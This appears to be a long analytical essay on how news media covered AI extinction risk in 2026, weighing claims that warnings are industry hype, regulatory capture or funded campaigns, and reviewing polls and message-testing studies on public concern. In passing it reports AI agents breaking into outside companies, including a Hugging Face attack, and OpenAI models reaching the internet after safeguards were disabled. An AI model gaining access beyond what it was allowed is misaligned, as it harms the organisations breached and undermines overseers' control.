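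The researchers also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The figures below are shares of each group's articles on AI harms.

| Risk covered | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
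| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Outlets with similar amounts of coverage could be writing about different things. On malicious use, right-leaning outlets worried that officials would make AI "woke", while left-leaning ones worried about far-right propaganda. On safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about weak guardrails and right-leaning ones about extinction. Right-leaning outlets also raised existential risk more often in the 27-country sample, in 9.1% of their articles on harms compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. This difference may not have lasted, since by autumn 2026 Sanders was sounding the alarm and Trump was dismissing it. The right-leaning American sample was also small, at roughly 460 articles.

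Neither analysis measured how much space journalists gave to AI's benefits. But among articles describing an effect of AI, GPT-4o found no harm in about half of the 27-country sample and about 41% of the six-country sample. Most of these articles presumably described benefits, and articles about harms may have mentioned benefits too.

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a British study from 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute found that nearly 60% of articles on AI centred on industry products and announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Coverage in September 2026 was rather similar, with most of the quotes coming from two Anthropic researchers and half a dozen chief executives.

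### Did the industry impose the story?

The British science writer Philip Ball thinks the reliance on insiders explains why people take the extinction story seriously at all. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argued that the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its leaders as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. When Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender made a related complaint about how news coverage established who counted as an expert.

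*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) describes CNN asking Coxon how AI might cause extinction. Coxon pointed to the OpenAI hack, which anyone who read the news could have done. Ball is right that the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything more, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting what it will do to civilisation.

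Ball's claim about where the story came from is weaker. The industry has certainly brought the story more attention, but outsiders told it first. Ball himself names Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the people who gave the warning earlier, and none of them ran an AI company.

Ball also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. Other critics are less generous and make three distinct accusations: that warnings advertise the product, that they help shut out competitors, and that they come from a well-funded campaign.

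### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about what a technology can do but presents them as a threat. His main targets were academics and journalists, but others have since applied the idea to AI companies. A customer may think that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation is also capable of handling the accounts. The investor Michael Burry suggested that talk of danger supplied useful "hype & puffery" before companies sell shares to the public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*.

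The timing fits his theory, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. But these companies are nearly always about to launch something or raise money, so almost any warning would look well timed.

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If the warnings were advertising, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Outsiders can't check Coxon's account, but an early warning from Altman is on record. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and years before he had a chatbot to sell, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

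Several major AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after Amodei's essay, while shares in the security firm CrowdStrike rose by nearly 14%, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*. Investors didn't react as if the essay were an advertisement, though their reaction is evidence of its effect rather than Amodei's motive. Anthropic had no public share price to fall, and the analyst Gene Munster still thought the company could have a "blockbuster" flotation.

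Warnings also haven't obviously made the public trust the people giving them. In July 2023, after the first wave of letters, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, published a poll in which 82% of respondents said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. But people can distrust a company and still be impressed by its product, so the poll is weak evidence about whether warnings work as advertising.

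Pauses are a better test because they cost money. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, and OpenAI's training pause presumably delayed a product. But Meta also delayed its Muse models over safety and security worries, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, and Zuckerberg called this part of "day-to-day work" while opposing a wider slowdown. We can infer from a short delay that a company worries about releasing a faulty product, but not that its leaders fear extinction.

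Some people have risked much more, and their conduct makes no sense as product marketing. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, which means giving up some years of very high pay.

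Stories about dangerous AI can also help a company by shifting blame. Journalists widely described OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the models a route to the internet, and she thought OpenAI lacked proper security. Even if nobody planned the "gone rogue" story, a firm may well prefer it, alarming as it is, to an embarrassing story about its staff.

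### Danger as a case for rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it should oversee. When critics of the AI companies use the term, they usually mean that warnings will lead governments to pass rules that large firms can afford to follow and small ones can't. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but opposed limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Burry thought a slowdown would help incumbents just as competition was "coming up fast".

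If the critics are right, the companies are likely to seek permission to cooperate with each other and rules that burden others, while resisting rules that bind themselves. Some of the evidence fits. Amodei asked for relief from antitrust law so that laboratories could coordinate. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China's state-run Global Times, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

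Other evidence fits badly with the view that pacing AI development is a scheme to protect the incumbents. Altman said that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before acting. Amodei's evaluators would go into frontier companies, not start-ups. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) went on to propose a law with mandatory testing and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and those limits would bind the leaders first. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes broad federal pre-emption of state laws. A company that wanted one convenient set of rules would normally welcome such pre-emption. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks and called pacing a "ninja move", expected that industry-wide coordination could end up giving open-source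 AI an advantage.

OpenAI's lobbying record is mixed. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and supporting state legislation. A firm trying to shut out small rivals would have had some reason to support the earlier proposals. OpenAI behaved more like a company that favours regulation in general but opposes whichever bill is about to pass. This is a good reason to discount its speeches, but it isn't regulatory capture.

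A columnist for ITWeb describes a broader kind of capture: companies don't need to write any rules if they can decide which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. This is more plausible, and September's news fits it fairly well. The column's comparison with tobacco is less helpful, because cigarette makers told the public that their product was safer than it was. If Coxon is right about what executives say in private, AI companies may be doing a milder version of this, and the public has heard too little alarm from them.

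David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that if Anthropic and OpenAI think superintelligence is too dangerous, they can agree not to build it. Amodei's usual answer is that if careful companies stopped, less careful ones or authoritarian states would build it first. He may well believe this, but a purely greedy executive would say the same. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who thinks the company's safety standards are far too low, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

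### Danger as a funded campaign

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that a few wealthy donors, many of them connected to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), have paid for a network of institutes, fellowships and media projects that spread fear of extinction. She attributes most of the seemingly spontaneous outcry to this money.

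Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded the Center for AI Safety. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. People with money in AI now also fund election campaigns on both sides of the debate over regulating it. Readers of an open letter have reason to ask who paid its organisers.

If money explained the alarm, though, it would be rare among people who don't receive any. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely. Hubinger and the employees who signed the July letter are paid by companies whose business would suffer if governments acted on their warnings. Some readers wondered whether Coxon's resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign, but their suspicion alone doesn't show that it was, and he denied that it was a "marketing stunt". Funding probably explains much of how often the public hears the warning and how polished it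 is, but not why so many people who understand the technology believe it.

### Interest and truth

A speaker's motives affect how far we should rely on their word, but we can't infer from them whether the speaker is right. Someone who gains from warning about AI risk may still have evidence for the warning.

A self-interested warning can be weak evidence of danger without being evidence of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would warn of catastrophe with 90% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't. Its warning should multiply a listener's odds by 90/60, or 1.5, so someone who started at 10% should rise to about 14%. Now suppose a researcher would resign in protest with 5% probability if the danger were real and 1% if it weren't. The resignation should multiply the same listener's odds by 5, raising 10% to about 36%.

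The second calculation gives the whistleblower's warning somewhat too much weight. Thousands of people work at these companies, so even if nearly all of them disagreed, one would probably resign in alarm eventually, and journalists would report it. People who already fear AI are also more likely to take jobs in alignment, so Hubinger's estimate partly reflects who applies to work in his field.

People who play down AI risk also have business interests at stake. Huang would lose sales if laboratories bought fewer chips, and Zuckerberg would face new restrictions if Congress took Amodei's advice. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because of Anthropic's flotation has as much reason to doubt Huang's "0%".

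Readers who discount what everyone says are left with the claims that outsiders can check. Amodei's forecast about botnets rests largely on his judgment, but independent investigators have examined the Hugging Face attack and published what they found. Embedded evaluators could produce more evidence of that kind. Anthropic had begun working with them by November 2026, and how useful their reports are will depend on who pays them and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

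## What coverage does to awareness and concern

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, 69% of Americans said they had kept up with reports that leading AI companies wanted development to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. It is much harder to tell whether that news changed their minds. More than half a century of research has generally found that news changes which subjects people think and talk about more than it changes their opinions.

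### How news sets the agenda

In the best-known study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential election. They asked each voter which problems the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television bulletins that gave the town nearly all its political news. The prominence of the main issues in the news and in voters' answers had a correlation of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. They thought this fitted the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

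Even a correlation that high doesn't prove that coverage raises concern. It covers only a handful of issues, and the war in Vietnam would have pushed up both coverage and worry even if neither affected the other. Editors may also cover what already worries their readers. McCombs and Shaw thought this unlikely, because none of the nine outlets came from Chapel Hill and five were national, but they accepted that their correlations didn't prove that coverage influenced voters. The same problem affects any comparison of AI coverage with worry about AI since the launch of ChatGPT, because the technology itself could be driving both.

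In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch what looked like the previous evening's network news on four consecutive days. The researchers had spliced old stories into some of the tapes. In the first experiment, 13 people saw a total of 18 minutes about weaknesses in American defence, while 15 others saw nothing on the subject. A day after the last broadcast, the first group ranked defence second among eight national problems, up from sixth. The other group's ranking of defence did not change.

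These groups were tiny, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond a day. In a second experiment, stories about pollution moved it from fifth place to second, but 21 minutes on inflation had no measurable effect. Viewers had already rated inflation's importance at an average of 18.5 out of 20, so they could hardly become more concerned.

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, randomised the timing of real news coverage on a national scale. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and each prepared an article. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks they expected to be similar and randomly chose one for the articles to run in. They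 did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, and counted Twitter posts about the wider policy area.

Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by about the sixth. The experiment's usually quoted figure, a 62.7% increase, is easy to misread because it compares a week's extra posts with an average day's volume. Compared with the whole week's volume, the increase was 10.4%, or about 13,000 posts, which is still a lot for about three small outlets. The increase came largely from more people posting, with 23.9% more individual authors on the first day. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took.

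So a campaigner doesn't need the front page of a national newspaper to get people talking. But King and colleagues counted posts, so a post mocking a story counted the same as one from a frightened reader. They also chose quiet weeks and ruled out breaking news, and AI was not among the 11 areas they studied. The shift in the balance of opinion counts slightly against the attention-first view, because it suggests that what the articles argue has some effect on what people then say in public.

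A news story can also change what readers believe without changing how they feel about the subject. Anand, King and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* with about 15,000 readers of Focus Online, a large German news site. Volunteers saw a copy of the home page carrying a short item that was either true or false, then answered three questions. Of those who saw a true report that crime was falling, 68.5% afterwards said it had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw a false report that it was rising. Yet the two groups felt about equally safe walking alone after dark, and their support for facial recognition in public places was about the same. Items on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap produced the same pattern.

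These results give some support to both sides of the AI dispute. Readers believed the false items readily enough to suggest that people do absorb errors in coverage, but their attitudes and policy preferences hardly changed. They had only glanced at a home page once, though, and months of coverage may do more. Anand and colleagues also ran the crime item as an advert from an invented website, and it moved readers' knowledge by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 33.3 for the same item in the news column. A campaign that can't get its message into the news can apparently achieve much of the same effect by advertising.

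### Experiments on AI coverage

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, has tested the effects of AI coverage directly. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and divided them into ten groups of 50. Each group saw one news article or video about AI and human extinction. Before and after seeing it, participants ranked the events they thought might cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

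On average, 40% of participants either added AI to their list or moved it higher, ranging from 26% for the least effective article or video to 64% for the most effective. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did somewhat better than articles. A follow-up, *AI x risk in the news*, used a rating from 0 to 10 before and after each item, and also looked at whether people trusted the source and would vote for a moratorium on AI.

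The 40% is probably too high as an estimate of how much coverage changes belief. People who have just watched a video about AI killing everyone will think of AI when they list possible causes of extinction for the second time in a few minutes, whether or not the video convinced them. There was no comparison group that watched something else, which would have shown how much people's answers change anyway. With only 50 people in each group, the margin of error on any one result is up to 14 points either way, so the ranking of individual articles and videos means little.

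The Observatory didn't follow up with these participants, but it pointed to earlier research in which about half of such an effect lasted. If that holds for AI, about one person in five would still rank it higher some time later, which would be a large effect for a single article.

### Naming AI without a prompt

The Observatory also has the longest series on awareness in the strict sense. Each survey asks 300 American adults on Prolific to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Respondents count as aware if they write "AI", "robots" or "computers", but not if they write only "technology". Otto, reporting for the Observatory, puts awareness at 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the fourth survey.

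With samples this small, chance can move the figure by several points. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. For p = 0.24 and n = 300 it gives 0.048, or about 5 points, so the true share probably lies between 19% and 29%. The margin on a change between two surveys is wider, because both contain error. The rise from 15% to 24% is 9 points, give or take about 6, so it is probably real but could be quite small. The rise from 12% to 15% may be chance. The increase over the whole series is 17 points, give or take 6, which is far too large to be chance.

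That calculation assumes a random sample, but Prolific's users are volunteers who tend to be more liberal and better educated than the average American. This bias affects the level more than the trend, as long as the same sort of people keep signing up. Otto calls the method rough, admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and doesn't think the 24% means much by itself. He is more confident that awareness is rising, which the calculation supports.

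The question also counts some people who know about the risk as unaware, such as those who think nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are all more likely than AI to end humanity. News about other threats can therefore lower the figure even if no one forgets about AI. In April 2026, during the conflict with Iran, fear of a new world war rose from sixth place to second in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. A war scare like that could push AI off some people's lists.

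Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a figure that made headlines in September 2026. Most of the gap between that figure and the 24% comes from the questions. Quinnipiac's pollsters supplied the idea, asked about a potential threat, and counted the 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned along with the 38% who were "very" concerned. The Observatory's respondents had to think of AI unprompted and rank it among their top three catastrophes.

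If both figures described the same population, at least 49% of Americans would be worried about AI and human survival when a pollster asked, but wouldn't themselves have listed AI among the most likely causes of extinction. I wouldn't call that concern fake, but we can't assume these people think about the subject between polls.

Answers to other poll questions from the second half of September varied so widely that a campaigner or a company could find almost any level of alarm to quote. One of these questions comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the results.

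| Answer | Share of US adults | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 39% | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 53% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Slowing AI development would be a good thing | 55% | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times |
| AI in the US is developing too quickly | 64% | AP-NORC, in Labow |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

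Even the 39% needs context, because only 11% of the same respondents thought AI was having a positive impact, and the other half weren't sure or didn't answer.

### Has concern risen?

Polls can show a change in concern only when the same pollster repeats the same question. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI, and Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 73% were concerned. The two pollsters asked about different things and offered different answer choices, so we can learn almost nothing from comparing their results.

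In one of the longer survey series, Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, then stood at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The jump followed both the launch of ChatGPT and the open letters, so the data can't show which of them mattered. The share did not rise further over the next two years of coverage. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, though they also let people answer that it did equal amounts of both.

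Polls that repeated the same questions in 2026 gave mixed results. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it first asked the question in March. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin on the difference about 4, so the 3-point rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, which it described as "little changed" since March, even though the summer's break-ins and September's warnings had happened in between.

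YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September for The Economist, gives a more dramatic account in its headline. Both pollsters may be right, because YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were, while Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives. A person could think AI is a serious danger to the world and still expect it to be useful at work.

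Some apparent increases in concern come only from a change in the questionnaire. Gazzetta reported that AI had entered the top ten American fears for the first time, with harm to the political process in third place (51.9% afraid or very afraid) and harm to the economy in seventh (49.7%). But 2026 was the first year the Chapman researchers asked specifically about AI, so these fears could hardly have made the list before. The survey is more useful as a baseline, since it shows that about half of Americans already had these fears between 7 and 21 April, before the summer's incidents and the September warnings.

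### September 2026 as a test case

The effect of alarming coverage in September 2026 is hard to separate from the effects of other events, even though the coverage rose suddenly and several pollsters were running surveys. The warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei came soon after AI agents had broken into outside companies, while residents were fighting the construction of data centres and workers were worrying about their jobs. The Straits Times mentioned most of these in a single article about the poll.

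OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, so the August Reuters/Ipsos poll came after that news but before Coxon resigned. The change between August and September is therefore a rough test of what the warnings added. Given the margin of error, the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 7 points. So the warnings are unlikely to have transformed opinion on this question within two weeks, but they could have moved it by a few points, and each point represents more than two million adults.

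The Observatory's experiments imply a larger effect. If 69% of Americans followed the news, 40% of those became more concerned and half of the effect lasted, concern would have risen by about 14 points. This is only a rough check, because the measures differ and some of those people had already heard similar warnings. Still, it suggests that half-following a story in ordinary life raises concern much less than reading an article for a paid study.

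It is also unclear what it would mean to credit the break-ins rather than the coverage. Hardly anyone outside the companies involved experienced the Hugging Face attack directly, and the public would not have known about it without news reports. It is more useful to distinguish reports of something that has happened from reports of what somebody fears will happen. Campaigners can arrange more of the second kind, but they can't arrange more incidents.

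Data centres and jobs are different, because people can experience their effects without news coverage. A family that hears the hum of a data centre at night, or a graduate who can't find work, may tell a pollster that AI is harmful without having heard of Coxon. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and were also concerned about jobs. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. If warnings about losing control had been the main source of public concern, the share more concerned about autonomous agents would probably have been higher.

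Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't won't show how coverage affects concern, because worried people are more likely to follow the news in the first place. Experience with AI can also distort the comparison. In the Chapman survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Frequent users probably also read more about AI, so the comparison might make coverage look calming when it isn't.

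A better way to test the effect of data centre disputes would be to poll counties with a disputed data centre and similar counties without one, asking the same question before and after September. If concern rose equally in both, local disputes would be a poor explanation for the rise. Job fears could be tested the same way, by comparing people in occupations more and less exposed to AI.

Coxon's resignation offers another opportunity, because almost nobody outside his circle expected it. A pollster who had spread interviews randomly over the days around 8 September could compare answers from just before and just after Coxon's posts. Slow causes such as unemployment would barely change in that time. But the comparison would show only the immediate effect, and Hubinger's statement followed within a day.

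Campaigners could also randomise their own publicity, as King and colleagues did with articles, by running a film or a series of reports in some cities and not in others. Even if they randomised individuals, they would need to survey about 4,100 people in each group, more than three times as many as Reuters/Ipsos interviewed in September, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 36% to 39%. Randomising whole cities would require more, because people in the same city tend to resemble each other.

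An experiment with four groups would best separate the effect of the incident from the effect of the warnings. One group would read a factual account of the break-in, another would read the warnings, a third would read both and a fourth would read about something else. Everyone would list possible causes of extinction before answering any question that mentioned AI, and would repeat the questionnaire a month later. If the warnings worked only on people who had also read about the break-in, campaigners would do better to save their money for the weeks after an incident. By late September 2026 it was too late to run this experiment properly in the United States, since most of the fourth group would already have heard the news. Researchers would need to have the questionnaire ready before the next incident and recruit people within a day or two of it.

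## Which messages move people, and toward what

In an American test of 18 messages, people responded most to warnings about jobs and children and least to warnings about extinction. This counts against the view that any coverage will do, since people would have responded about equally if content hardly mattered. It doesn't much support the quality-first view either, because the messages differed in subject and style, and nobody compared accurate ones with inaccurate ones.

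### Jobs first, extinction last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, run on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random, and picked the strongest and the weakest in each set. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A message picked as strongest and as weakest equally often scores about zero.

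Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last overall. The abstract slightly overstates this result when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups.

MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, so one has to rank last even if every message on the list would persuade them. The researchers had no control group that saw no message, and they didn't ask anyone to sign anything. Experiments that measured concern directly, including Hoes and Gilardi's and the Existential Risk Observatory's, found that reading about extinction raises it.

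Three messages are also a small sample of what someone might say about extinction. In the mental-health theme, a single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average, and without it the theme scored about zero. Better-written messages might also move extinction out of last place, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the ranking with three ideas from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, according to terror management theory. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. Finally, people remember information better when it relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers concede that they inferred all this from other fields and have no direct experiments on AI messages.

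The first explanation is the weakest. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues tried to reproduce a classic terror management result in 21 laboratories and failed. The messages about children also bring death to mind. In focus groups, people kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. Familiarity seems a better explanation, since a parent can easily picture a lonely child talking to a chatbot. Competition from other worries probably also matters. Among Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023, 36% said their reason was that other problems were more important, and 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction.

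The researchers openly want a public movement for AI regulation. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public engaged with AI risk, and a third author works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They believe extinction is a real risk, so they had no obvious reason to make the extinction message look bad. But Seismic had already concluded from its own survey that jobs and relationships were the way to reach people, and the message test confirmed its strategy.

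That survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Respondents marked where they stood between the two statements in each of 15 opposing pairs, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 20 groups with similar answers. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two groups in particular. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are educated and use AI heavily. They join protests and fear for their white-collar jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older, fairly affluent and progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry more about future generations than about their own work, and 60% think AI is regulated too little.

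The researchers chose these groups partly because they already take civic action, so they would presumably respond to many campaigns. The message test also took place only in the United States and compared groups by traits such as age, sex and vote, so we don't know whether World Guardians in Poland prefer a message about jobs to one about extinction.

### A different winner in Britain

Extinction also came last in a British experiment, but jobs did much less well there. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, describes the preregistered trial, which ran in March 2026. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and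 extinction 14. The scores appear to be relative, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act.

Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated preference. But that figure is for the whole sample, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign. Social Change Lab also works for campaigners. In its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that AI safety advocates could use immediately.

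Messages about jobs may do worse in Britain because the trial measured something different, or because Americans have less protection against losing their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they didn't see job loss as a reason to petition anyone.

Promoters of AI have also found that modest, practical messages work well. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the communications consultancy Teneo, reports that Britons responded better to the prospect of shorter health service waiting times than to grand visions of a society transformed by AI.

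### An evening at Harvard

A single sentence in a survey conveys much less than a full argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of an audience that heard the argument at length, at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

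About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so this was a move of only one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer.

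People's confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People who had previously heard little about the subject shifted most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
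|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' fall came from two people. The groups also started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with everyone else.

The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group, and the second survey came straight after the event. Some people may have raised their estimates to be polite to the speaker, Soares, who also wrote the book and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits but still treat the rise in confidence as a sign that people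 had updated their beliefs, although a persuasive speaker can make listeners more confident whether or not he is right.

A broader audience moved much less. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes an informal poll in which Americans each read one short argument. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate of the risk and 15% lowered it, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate and seven raised it.

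This is awkward for the quality-first side, because a fairer presentation apparently made people less worried. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments but became more worried, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. A reader of the poll suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which would be an easy way to test that explanation.

### Fear and something to do

For decades, psychologists have tested fear appeals (messages that try to persuade by frightening people), mostly on health topics. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by d = 0.29, a fairly small effect. They worked better when they also told people about something they could do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired.

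Peters, Ruiter and Kok reported less encouraging results in *Threatening Communication* (2013). They looked only at experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and that measured what people did. A greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond.

Someone frightened about superintelligence can't personally stop OpenAI in the way that a frightened smoker can quit. To meet the condition fully, a warning would have to offer a step that the listener can take and believes will help. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement offers no such step. The pause letter made a definite request, but to AI laboratories. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence may have been honest, but it gave the public nothing to do.

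Opponents of data centres have an easier task. According to the forum post that reported the British trial, a small-town petition in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a planned data centre. The post contrasts this with the biggest protest by PauseAI, a group campaigning against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. The numbers aren't comparable, because signing is much easier than marching, but the petitioners did have a local decision they could hope to change.

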